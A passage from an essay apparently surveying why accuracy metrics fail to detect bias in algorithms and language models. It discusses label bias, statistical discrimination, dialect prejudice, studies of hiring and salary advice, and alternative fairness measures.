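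A more realistic experiment shows how the choice of label can reward bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms in the same way on the hospital's data, but gave each a different target to predict. The table describes the patients that each algorithm placed in its top 3%. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
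|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that wanted the algorithm best at finding expensive patients would choose the first, which selects the fewest Black patients. The third is best at finding sick patients, and it selects almost twice as many Black patients. Choosing by cost would not have seemed strange, since the Society of Actuaries measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted costs when it compared ten widely used ones, including this one.

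The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, keeping the same patients, kinds of input and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in this case by checking the scores against better data, though the case is often used as a reason to distrust accuracy. The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills, but many testers have no second record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of courts that want to predict crime but have data only on arrests. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests for the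 same behaviour, and an algorithm that predicts arrests perfectly will overestimate how much crime they commit. Some researchers prefer to use arrests for violent crime, which they think depend less on where the police patrol.

In simulations, researchers also have the clean labels, so they can see errors that biased labels hide. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a face or a tumour. In one set-up, they left the outlines of men's faces alone and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women's. A model that learns to draw women's faces too small is then marked correct when it is scored against labels with the same error.

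Parikh and colleagues propose a way to look for such errors without clean labels. They train a model on part of the data, use it to label the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the existing labels. If one group has many more of these pixels, its labels may be biased. They warn that the differences may also come from the model's mistakes. The method should work best when only some of a group's labels are wrong, because a model trained on the same error every time will probably learn it.

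Adjusting a model's scores after training doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes experiments on artificial data with different kinds of bias built in. The adjustments corrected several kinds of bias, sometimes without any loss of accuracy, but they didn't correct bias in how the target was measured. This makes sense, because a developer who uses biased labels to equalise error rates isn't equalising the model's true error rates.

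It may also be impossible to tell from the data whether the labels are biased. If one group gets lower marks in an aptitude test, some people will take the marks at face value and others will assume that the groups are equally able and blame the test. The marks fit both views. No one could have learned from the hospital's billing data alone that equally ill patients received different amounts of care.

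### Tasks without a right answer

Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so "O bir doktor" can mean either "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor" (Deery and Bailey, 2022, *The Bias Dilemma*). Google Translate used to choose "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, and in 2018 it began to offer both. The old translations could not be counted as errors, because either pronoun was correct. But when Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate a Turkish text about John's brother, who is a nurse, it called the brother "she" in English. Here the same bias caused an error, because the text made the nurse's gender clear.

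Deery and Bailey then compare tasks that leave a system different amounts of freedom in its output, to show where developers can insist on unbiased output without making the system worse at its job. A speech recogniser has to transcribe a sexist sentence, and a translator has to keep its meaning. A system that captions a photo of a woman kitesurfing has many accurate captions to choose from, so developers don't have to accept "A disobedient wife". A chatbot that answers a question about how wives should behave has the most freedom.

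The comparison also suggests that accuracy is least useful as a test of bias where developers have the most room to remove that bias. The more answers a task allows, the fewer biased answers count as errors. For example, several chatbots suggested lower salaries for women. Advice on careers or relationships is probably similar, since two people with the same question could get very different but equally defensible answers.

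In open-ended writing, bias may be visible only across many answers. If a user asks a chatbot 100 times for a story about a surgeon, and the surgeon is always a man, no single story contains a mistake. To call the set biased, a tester has to decide what share of the surgeons should be women, which could be half or the share among real surgeons.

The same question arises for image search. Deery and Bailey discuss an example from Suresh and Guttag, who note that 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women in 2018 and ask whether a search for "CEO" should show 5% women. Google changed its results to show more women. An accurate 5% might reinforce the idea that bosses are men, but a higher share might hide how few women get the job.

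### Discrimination that pays

A stereotype can also make a system more accurate when the test is representative and the labels are correct. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a person's group to guess something harder to observe, such as skill.

Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and a model's only input is their sex. If it gives everyone the same answer, it is right 50% of the time. If it accepts all the men and rejects all the women, it is right 60% of the time, both overall and for each sex, so the accuracy gap between the sexes is zero. Yet it has rejected all 40 qualified women and accepted all 40 unqualified men. Employers have more information about applicants than this, but knowing an applicant's sex can still make their predictions more accurate if the other information is incomplete.

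The economist Gary Becker proposed detecting prejudice by what it costs the prejudiced person. A lender who dislikes a group will hold its members to a higher standard and so turn away some good borrowers. Those who get loans should then repay more often than other borrowers. This comparison is known as the outcome test. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* lists "outcome test" as another name for equal precision, a machine learning criterion that requires the people a system approves to have good outcomes equally often in every group.

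The outcome test detects lost profit, much as a performance-based metric detects lost accuracy. It can't detect statistical discrimination, because a lender loses no money by using race to predict repayment accurately. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to find unequal treatment, but not to someone who wants to find only prejudiced lenders.

The test can also miss prejudice. Suppose half of the applicants in one group have a 95% chance of repaying and half have an 81% chance, and a bank approves them all. In a second group of the same size, half have an 88% chance and half have an 81% chance, and the bank approves only those with an 88% chance. Approved borrowers then repay 88% of the time in both groups, so the outcome test shows no difference. But the bank has refused applicants in the second group who had an 81% chance of repaying, while approving applicants in the first group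 with the same chance.

If the bank treated everyone alike and approved all of them, the second group's repayment rate would fall to 84.5%, and the test would wrongly indicate that the bank was harder on the first group. This happens because the test compares average borrowers instead of those who only just qualify, whose treatment is what the test is meant to assess. Economists call this infra-marginality.

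The outcome test also depends on choosing the right outcome. The health algorithm would have come close to passing if the outcome had been cost, since Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same costs.

### Accurate generalisations about people

Whether a developer should remove a bias that makes a system more accurate depends partly on what the accuracy is good for. Deery and Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy, which means getting the facts right, from normative correctness, which means reflecting the world as it ought to be. They want a camera to be accurate even when it records something wrong, such as a robbery. But they expect decency from people, and wouldn't excuse a sexist remark on the grounds that it reflects how others talk.

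In 2016, researchers found that a model of word meanings completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Deery and Bailey argue that the answer was sexist because it accurately reflected how people had used those words.

Deery and Bailey think this leaves developers with a dilemma. Removing the association also removes information about how people use language, which researchers who study prejudice and programs that sort texts by topic or tone may need. Keeping it may pass the prejudice on to more people, whose writing may then become training data for later models. Deery and Bailey don't claim that one side always wins, but they would generally leave the model alone and correct its output as far as the task allows. Live captions of a speech by Donald Trump, for example, should include anything offensive he says, so that viewers can hold him to account.

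The dilemma is probably less common than it looks. Deery and Bailey say themselves that it arises only if a model is biased because it is accurate. They discuss an argument by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that language models underrepresent the writing of marginalized people and so don't reflect language use accurately. Deery and Bailey reply that even a model trained on everything people had ever written would associate nurses with "she". This seems right, but removing such associations can reduce accuracy only slightly. The neural system that Zhao and colleagues corrected lost only 1.4 points on ordinary text, and 1.3 of those came from replacing names with placeholders. Researchers who study prejudice can also keep an uncorrected copy of a model without giving it to everybody else.

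A generalisation can also be accurate about a group and wrong about a person. About 90% of American nurses were women in the statistics behind WinoBias, so "she" is a good guess for an unknown nurse but a bad one for a nurse described as John's brother. In such cases, accuracy and fairness both require the system to use the better information. They conflict only when there is no better information, or when it is impractical to get.

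Some philosophers hold that even an accurate inference can wrong the person it is about. Deery and Bailey quote Rima Basu, who imagines a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator of who is on the staff. Someone who assumed that a Black person there was on the staff would usually be correct, but Basu considers it wrong to assume this from skin colour alone.

Legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the wrong depends on how the person came to have the trait. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) discusses her example of an insurer that charges a woman more for life insurance because her partner has abused her. Victims of abuse may well die younger on average, so the prediction can be accurate. But the insurer adds to the harm of the abuse and uses the abuse as its reason for doing so. Hellman calls this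 compounding injustice and counts it as a moral reason against the higher price, though other reasons can outweigh it.

American law already forbids some generalisations that may be accurate. In *Reed v. Reed*, the Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates, even though men in Idaho in 1970 may well have had more business experience on average. Hellman's explanation is that women had less experience because others had kept them out of business, so the law punished them for an earlier injustice.

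Eidelson doubts that this explains what is wrong with most predictive algorithms. Suppose a state uses a personality test that predicts violence to decide which prisoners to release early, and one prisoner does badly because of childhood abuse. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks the state does not exploit the abuse or express any acceptance of it. Many predictors are like this. Employment history, for example, would help to predict job performance even in a just society. Hellman replies that such cases do involve a wrong, and suggests that her intuitions and Eidelson's may simply differ.

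Eidelson's own objection is to "patterned inequality", in which the people with worse jobs, less money and lower status come disproportionately from one race or sex. If employers always choose the applicants who will perform best, they will mostly choose people who have had better opportunities, and so preserve the pattern, even if they predict performance perfectly. So Eidelson does not mainly blame prediction, accurate or not. Imperfect predictions do make things worse, however, because disadvantaged people who would perform well tend to look less promising beforehand.

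Accuracy itself deserves some suspicion, because past bias can help produce it. If employers expect members of a group to be less skilled and rarely hire them, they have less reason to acquire the skills, and the expectation becomes true. An algorithm trained on the results will then be accurate partly because earlier employers made the same prediction. A test on the same data can confirm the prediction, but it can't show what would have happened if employers had behaved differently.

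Basu, Hellman and Eidelson disagree about why accurate discrimination is wrong and about what testers should look for. Hellman thinks it matters why a person has the trait that counts against them, but few datasets record this. Eidelson's view implies that testers should look at who ends up with the jobs and loans, which is easier to count. But a more equal share of loans is not always an improvement. Eidelson accepts that if a bank relaxed its rules and many of the new Black borrowers lost their homes, the stricter rules might do more to reduce inequality, even though fewer Black applicants would get loans.

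## Whether biases that cost no accuracy harm people

The ethical claim depends on its fifth step, that some biases that do not reduce performance are still wrong and developers ought to remove them. If such biases never affected anyone outside a laboratory, developers could reasonably work on something else. Researchers have found many stereotypes in language models that do not lower any task score, but it is harder to establish how often those stereotypes affect people.

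### What models assume from a dialect

Chatbots make somewhat more mistakes when users write in African American English. But a model can understand a dialect well and still associate its speakers with bad qualities. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this by adapting the matched guise technique, in which linguists play people recordings in two dialects and ask them what the speakers are like.

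They gave language models tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and their translations into standard American English. They put each tweet into a prompt like "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. Besides 2,019 translated pairs, they used about 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. The unpaired tweets give less control but are more realistic, since people who speak differently often write about different things.

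The adjectives came from surveys of American stereotypes that began in 1933. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three were among the five that Americans most often applied to African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, the models were far more positive. GPT-4 linked them only to good qualities, such as "brilliant", but linked the dialect only to bad ones, such as "lazy". Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have improved only the open statements. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that GPT-3 openly linked to African Americans averaged 0.22, and those from GPT-3.5, its successor trained with such feedback, averaged 1.05. The adjectives linked to the dialect averaged −1.15 for GPT-3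 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, which is not a significant difference.

The models also linked African American English to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

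These trials have no correct verdicts, so bias cannot lower a model's accuracy on them. Even if they had correct verdicts, a model could convict one group more often and still be equally accurate for both, just as the bank's model approved fewer people in one group but was equally accurate for both.

Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did, which is a rough sign that they handled the dialect better. But they also showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. Anyone who tracked only performance on the dialect would have seen steady improvement.

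The extra swearing that Harvey and colleagues found in some of these tweets probably does not fully explain the stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of the dialect separately, such as leaving out "is" or using "finna" for the near future, and each evoked the stereotypes. But the models are now old; the newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Tweets rated side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs to test somewhat newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one they call GPT-4.0-mini, presumably GPT-4o mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, six good and six bad, such as intelligence and stupidity. Each prompt contained either a single tweet or both versions together. Kondapally and colleagues ran each prompt five times and kept the most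 common rating.

Two of their measures are:

Cohen's d = average difference between the paired ratings ÷ standard deviation of those differences

counterfactual gap = average difference between the paired ratings, ignoring its direction

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If a model rates the standard version one point higher in one pair and one point lower in the next, d is zero but the gap is not. The two measures therefore differ in much the same way as accuracy drop and flip rate.

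All three models rated the standard versions as more articulate when given one tweet at a time, with d between about 0.59 and 0.69. For determination, d was below 0.2. The bias generally grew when the models were given both versions together, most clearly in DeepSeek-V3. Its d rose by 52% on average, and the share of traits with d above 0.5 rose from 67% to 91%, or every trait except determination. In these comparisons, it gave standard English an average of 3.31 for articulation and African American English 1.83. It also rated the tweets in African American English as lazier, at 3.02 compared with 2.12, which is harder to defend as a judgement about spelling and grammar.

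The results for Llama 3.1 8B are less reliable. It refused to rate about 40% of the tweets presented alone but only 11% of the pairs. Kondapally and colleagues left out the refusals, so the two conditions cover different tweets. The model's ratings also varied a lot between runs, and random variation inflates the counterfactual gap. Presenting the tweets together did not consistently increase the bias in other versions of Llama.

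Kondapally and colleagues argue that side-by-side comparison is closer to how employers would use a model to rank candidates. This is partly right, but when two tweets have the same meaning, dialect is almost the only difference a model can respond to. Two real applications also differ in experience and qualifications, so dialect might matter less to the ranking.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias larger. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models were more positive when race was explicit. But the two experiments are not quite comparable, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a piece of writing. A model could have learned to praise the group without learning to praise the dialect.

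### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three established bias tests and found little or no bias. For 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, GPT-4 correctly said that there was not enough information.

They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test, based on one psychologists use to study unconscious bias. The model gets a list of words such as "home", "wedding", "salary" and "office", and must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. In one version with "black" and "white" instead of names, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to white and all eight unpleasant ones to black. Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed a bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

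Unlike BBQ, this test doesn't let the model answer "unknown", so it shows which way GPT-4 leans when it has to choose.

Bai and colleagues also gave the models decisions that have no right answer, so bias in them cannot lower an accuracy score. In one task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then says which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Seven of the eight models tended to give Ben the management workshop. In another task, GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a job as a secretary and the white candidate for one as an executive.

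The decisions were less biased than the word associations, and the models refused to make about 20% of them. The models also favored gay candidates, so the bias did not always hurt the marginalized group. An important limitation is that the model writes the profiles itself. It may give Julia an interest in weddings and then sensibly take that interest into account. This shows how a model fills in missing information about a woman, but a real Julia would send her own résumé, which might include a degree in management.

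### From associations to decisions

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2024) argues that results like these should not surprise anyone. Language models learn a vast number of associations from text, and developers then train them to avoid offensive ones on a limited range of prompts. Outside that range, much of the original pattern remains, so a researcher can usually construct a prompt that reveals a stereotype. Researchers also have no agreed way to choose prompts, so producing a large effect is not too hard. And developers would not want to remove every association with gender, since some, such as the one between women and yoga, are probably accurate.

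Jessica suggests judging such findings by how likely the task is to occur in practice. If employers use models to rank résumés, for example, researchers should study that task and compare the results with those of people who do it without a model.

The dialect experiments do not meet this standard. Kondapally and colleagues measured only associations, and they say their findings do not translate directly into decisions. The adjectives and occupations in the study by Hofmann and colleagues are also associations, because the models matched words to tweets and did not choose between applicants. The verdicts and sentences in that study are decisions, as are the workshops and jobs in the study by Bai and colleagues, but all are hypothetical, and no court decides a murder case from one tweet. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge constructing the details of their tasks, but note that some companies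 already analyze applicants' social media posts automatically, which would expose a model to dialect.

Experiments on more realistic tasks have had mixed results. Basu and Chakraborty found that swapping names and other demographic details changed fewer decisions than trivial edits did, so a bias in word associations may not show up when a model assesses a real case. But the models Sorokovikova and colleagues tested suggested different salaries to different users, often lower ones to women. People do ask chatbots for salary advice, and a woman who follows it may ask for less money than a man in the same position.

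The salary result supports the ethical claim better than the death sentences do, although the harm it points to is less dramatic. It also shows that Jessica's standard does not reduce to accuracy, because a common task can have no right answer.

A representational harm can occur without a decision, but only if somebody sees the output. A chatbot that tells Julia to run the wedding workshop may insult her even if no workshop takes place. The probability that GPT-4 assigns to "lazy" after a tweet cannot harm anyone in this way until it influences something that a person reads. Associations inside a model are therefore better evidence that it could harm people than that it has.

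### Two separate quantities

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that association bias and empirical fairness can be completely independent. Association bias is systematic differences in how a model represents words for different groups, and empirical fairness is equal performance for the people in those groups. Their argument contradicts the assumption, made by many researchers, that reducing stereotyped associations in a model will also make it work more equally well for different users.

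Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, and a model that classifies their writing as positive, negative or neutral. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word, and nobody uses the name of their own. Southerners, for instance, use "northern" negatively in a quarter of what they write. The model learns these associations, so it is biased against all four groups, but it classifies everyone's writing perfectly.

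Now suppose a developer removes the bias against northerners by removing the negative association with "northern". This doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, and it creates a performance gap that hurts southerners, because the model no longer has any basis for labelling a quarter of what they write. If it guesses at random among the three labels in those cases, its accuracy for southerners falls from 100% to about 83%.

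Removing bias from a group's name would improve performance for that group only if its members used the name more often than other people, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite several studies that suggest it is often false. For example, Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. The assumption does hold for slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use.

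Cabello and colleagues then compared the two quantities in 13 models, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They measured association bias in three ways, using "he", "she" and 60 occupations. They measured performance by having the models fill in a missing word in a sentence and checking how well the answers matched those of men and women who had done the same task. RoBERTa's base version was among the most biased by one association measure, but its performance gap between men and women was among the smallest.

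The paper reports only whether each correlation was positive or negative, but the correlations can be calculated from its published scores. Pairing the three measures of association with the two of performance gives six correlations. If bias towards either sex counts equally, five of them lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is about 0.62, so on that pair of measures, models with stronger stereotypes tended to have larger performance gaps. One such result out of six could easily be chance. But with only 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation. It gives little evidence that stereotypes and performance gaps are related, and doesn't show that they are independent.

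The experiment also covers only gender and English, and its models are much smaller and older than current chatbots. The thought experiment does not have these limits. It proves that the two quantities can diverge, but not how often they do. Hofmann and colleagues found another example in larger models, whose performance on African American English improved with size while their covert prejudice got worse.

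This supports a third position in the dispute over performance-based metrics, namely that stereotyped associations and unequal performance are separate quantities and neither can be used to measure the other. A survey that defines bias as a difference in performance therefore leaves out stereotyped associations. Critics who regard lost accuracy as a mere symptom of prejudice are also mistaken, because a speech recogniser may fail older speakers when its training data includes too few of them, without any stereotype about old age. Cabello and colleagues accordingly recommend that researchers who want equal performance work on it directly. They still see reason to reduce stereotyped associations, to prevent stereotyped text and bad inferences.

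### The work of being understood

Even when a system makes more errors for one group, the error rate may not reflect how much harm those errors do. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) used interviews and an online version of the same questionnaire to ask 215 people about their experiences with voice technology. The participants were mostly African American speakers in Atlanta, African American and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson.

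About 83% said they repeated themselves when a system failed to understand them. In Atlanta, 58% said they changed the way they spoke, and one Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. About half of all participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, said they gave up on the technology when it failed. Many knew that developers had not built these systems with them in mind but blamed themselves anyway. One person in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

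These biases do reduce accuracy, because they begin with recognition errors. A tester who compared word error rates would detect the problem, but not the shame some people feel in response to the errors. Two groups with the same error rate could suffer differently if one sees the errors as a glitch and the other as a judgment of how they speak.

By adapting, people can also hide a system's errors. Suppose a system recognises 95% of words in standard English and 80% in another dialect, and speakers of the dialect learn to imitate standard English until the system recognises 95% of their words too. If the company measures accuracy on recordings of actual use, it will find no gap. The recordings will also leave out people who have stopped using the system. Equal accuracy would depend on the dialect speakers' extra effort, which the company could mistake for an improvement in its system.

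Liang and Wassink did not survey speakers of standard English, who also have to repeat themselves to voice assistants, so their percentages do not show how much of the burden is due to dialect. Their participants were volunteers, some recruited at a conference of Black engineers, and may have stronger views on the subject than most people. The study is better evidence of which harms occur than of how common they are.

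### Equal accuracy and equal standing

Marilyn Zhang makes the most direct challenge to equal accuracy as a standard of fairness in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), which concerns algorithms that predict whether defendants will commit a crime if courts release them before trial. She argues that equal accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary for relational equality. The concept of relational equality comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that the point of equality is for people to be able to deal with each other as equals in a democracy. In her view, this requires basic capabilities, such as access to food and shelter, an adequate education, a free choice of occupation and a vote.

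Zhang gives two reasons why equal accuracy is not enough. The first is that one group may suffer more of the worst errors. COMPAS, a widely used risk algorithm, was about 60% accurate for both Black and white defendants, but it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often. That error can lead to needless detention, which is much worse for a defendant than a mistaken release.

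This first reason is an objection only to measuring overall accuracy, since comparing rates of wrongful detention reveals the problem. Zhang's second reason applies even if every error rate is equal across groups. Suppose an algorithm wrongly detains 20% of the harmless defendants in each group. In a neighbourhood where many people are already in prison, each further detention puts more strain on families, local organisations and the social networks people use to find jobs than it would elsewhere. Because of past and present injustice, such neighbourhoods in the United States are disproportionately Black. The same error rate therefore does more damage to Black communities, and no measure of the algorithm's performance would show this, because the difference lies in the neighbourhoods.

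To show that equal accuracy is not necessary for fairness either, Zhang proposes lowering the risk scores of Black defendants. Courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes, so the algorithm would become less accurate for Black defendants but not for white ones. Zhang considers this fairer because it would reduce the detentions that do the most to keep people from living as equals.

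One objection is that the additional crimes would have victims, often in the same neighbourhoods. Zhang replies that most of these crimes would be minor, and that only 1% of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C., were rearrested for violence. But courts chose to release those defendants under the existing rules, and the additional people released would have higher risk scores. Zhang's stronger reply is that even a few days in jail are associated with more crime later among low- and moderate-risk defendants, perhaps because they lose jobs and homes. An algorithm that accurately predicts crime before trial doesn't account for this later crime, so some of the accuracy that Zhang would give up may not be making anyone safer.

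The argument supports lower scores for people from neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates better than it supports lower scores for Black defendants as such. Yet the proposal would benefit a Black defendant from a wealthy suburb and not a white defendant from a high-incarceration neighbourhood. Zhang accepts that the details should depend on local incarceration rates and that the reasoning may extend to other communities. But Zhang argues that detaining Black defendants strengthens the public association of Black people with crime, a harm that does not depend on where the defendant lives.

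## What to measure instead, or as well

Testers who want to find biases that don't reduce accuracy can count changed decisions, compare outcomes between groups, score the text a model writes, or examine the model's internal workings. They can also start with the harm that worries them and derive a measure from it. These methods detect much that accuracy metrics miss, but their results often disagree, and some also respond to things other than bias.

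### Decisions that change with a name

The flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only an irrelevant feature changes, detects biases that cancel out in an accuracy score. But somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant. Basu and Chakraborty used 3,000 short cases from ten fields, and in some they swapped credentials, for example replacing a degree from MIT with one from "State University". Many employers would say the university matters, so a changed decision isn't clearly a bias.

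Two versions of a résumé can also differ in more than a name. In an example from *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a sales assistant has the same work history in every version, but the white man's version calls him "strong" and an "experienced business leader" where the others use different wording. If a model prefers him, it may be responding to the claim of leadership, which is relevant to the job.

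*HALF* (2025) reports flip rates in résumé screening from 9.1% for Claude 4 to 37% for a Llama model with one billion parameters. Some decisions like these would probably have changed if the model had simply run again on the same input. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studies hiring systems in which one model summarises a résumé and another assesses it. Of the cases that shifted furthest after a change of name, 72% to 88% also shifted unusually far when the system ran again with the same name, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

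The systems may still be biased. Borderline applicants' results vary from run to run, but they are also the results that a slight preference for some names can most easily change. A tester therefore needs to run each version several times and record which name benefits. The flip rate alone doesn't show which name benefits, because it is the same whether all the changes favor one group or half favor each.

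### Outcomes without an answer key

Another method is to compare how often each group gets the job, the loan or the interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet make hiring decisions. In earlier, simpler tests, telling models to avoid bias had seemed to be enough. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or sexes, even when the prompt told the models to avoid bias.

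If the groups have identical résumés, qualifications can't explain a gap like this. With real applicants they might, so a tester has to say what the outcome would have been without bias. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, build this into their definition. They measure how strongly a concept, such as "scientist", goes with each group, turn the results into shares, and compare these with reference shares that the tester chooses:

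bias = sum over all groups of |observed share − reference share|

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 stories about surgeons, and 80 of the surgeons are men. If the reference is half men and half women, the bias is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If 70% of real surgeons are men and the tester uses that as the reference, the bias is 0.2. Bommasani and Liang leave the choice of reference open so that people with different values can use the formula.

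Comparing outcomes catches differences that an accuracy score misses, such as the lower salary suggestions for women. But it doesn't detect unequal treatment when the overall outcomes are equal. For example, an employer could interview the same proportion of men and women, but choose the best-qualified men and pick the women at random.

### Stereotypes in generated text

For stories, letters and advice, testers can score the text itself. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, examine three metrics of this kind:

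- Marked Personas asks a model to describe itself as, say, a Black woman or a white woman, and counts the words that set one description apart from the other, such as "melanin-infused".
- Counterfactual Sentiment Bias asks for many completions of a sentence such as "My friend is a baker and we…", changes "baker" to "accountant", and compares how positive the completions are.
- Psycholinguistic Norms adds up scores that psychologists have given to individual words for emotions such as joy, fear and disgust.

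None of these three scores requires a correct answer, so they can detect a stereotype in an otherwise good story. However, Truong and colleagues point out that a sentiment score may miss patronising praise and that a list of words ignores context. A gloomy story about a janitor may also reflect low pay and long hours rather than contempt for janitors. The scores are on different scales, and none comes with a threshold for unacceptable bias.

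A judge model can take context into account, as in the study of ChatGPT and users' names, but judge models have biases of their own. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B score answers from 1 to 10, then added a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. The note lowered the score by 1.56 points on average. A note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point. Reviewers' opinions could be evidence of quality, which might justify some of the drop after the negative note but not the drop after the positive one.

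### Bias inside the model

Xu and colleagues then looked for the cause in the judge's activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads. They recorded the activations for an original answer and for the same answer with an irrelevant cue, such as a less prestigious author. The difference gives a direction in which the cue tends to shift the activations. Adding this direction to the activations for an original answer made the judge score it as if the cue were there. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue returned the score almost to its original level. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

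This method could warn a tester about individual verdicts without an answer key. A simple predictor based on these directions was given pairs of cases, one in which a cue had lowered the score and one in which it hadn't. On three benchmarks it had not seen, it correctly identified the case with the lowered score 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text was right about 63% of the time.

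An internal difference doesn't always affect the verdict. Activations distinguished answers with a negative cue from the originals about 97% of the time, including cases where the score stayed the same. Similarly, Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's internal representations exaggerated the biases in its training data, but the text it wrote did not. Both findings fit the view that a model's stereotyped associations and its behaviour are separate quantities.

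The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude. And it can only find the biases the tester looks for. Xu and colleagues' example of a cue for a negatively perceived social group is "provided by an extremist", and a judge's response to that is a poor guide to how it treats women or Muslims.

Activations may be more useful for repairing a bias than for measuring how much harm it does. Karvonen and Marks identified activation directions linked to race and gender, neutralised them while the model was running, and reduced the differences in interview rates in every scenario they tested.

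### Starting from a stated harm

A tester who starts with one of these metrics may end up measuring whatever is easiest to measure. Blodgett and colleagues recommend the opposite order:

1. Study what is already known outside computer science about language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right.
2. Say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.
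3. Examine how the people affected use language and technology in practice, and question how much power developers have over them.

Their case study shows how this would change a test. Programs that flag offensive posts tend to rate tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. A performance-based test would compare false alarm rates. But if the harm is that platforms silence people, a tester should count how many posts the platforms remove and how many readers the writers lose. If the harm is that people have to change how they write, the tester has to ask them about it. If the harm is that the program strengthens a belief that the dialect is "bad" English, the tester needs to study how the program affects what readers and moderators think of the dialect.

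Following the recommendations would also change which labels count as correct. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled fewer of these tweets as offensive after learning about the dialect. A tester who did not consider who the labellers were and what they knew could count a fair program as inaccurate.

The third recommendation goes further, because the people affected may not want the system at all. An accuracy test can't reveal this, and commercial motives often won't either, because they may lead a company to ignore a group altogether. Blodgett and colleagues retell a story in which an employee working on Siri's speech recognition asked about African American English, and the boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market".

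Working with the people affected takes time, and they may disagree with each other. Truong and colleagues accept this but think it makes involving those people more important, since researchers would otherwise rely on their own assumptions. They also ask researchers to record how the advice they received changed the measure, which would make it harder to consult people only for show.

### Injustice in place of harm

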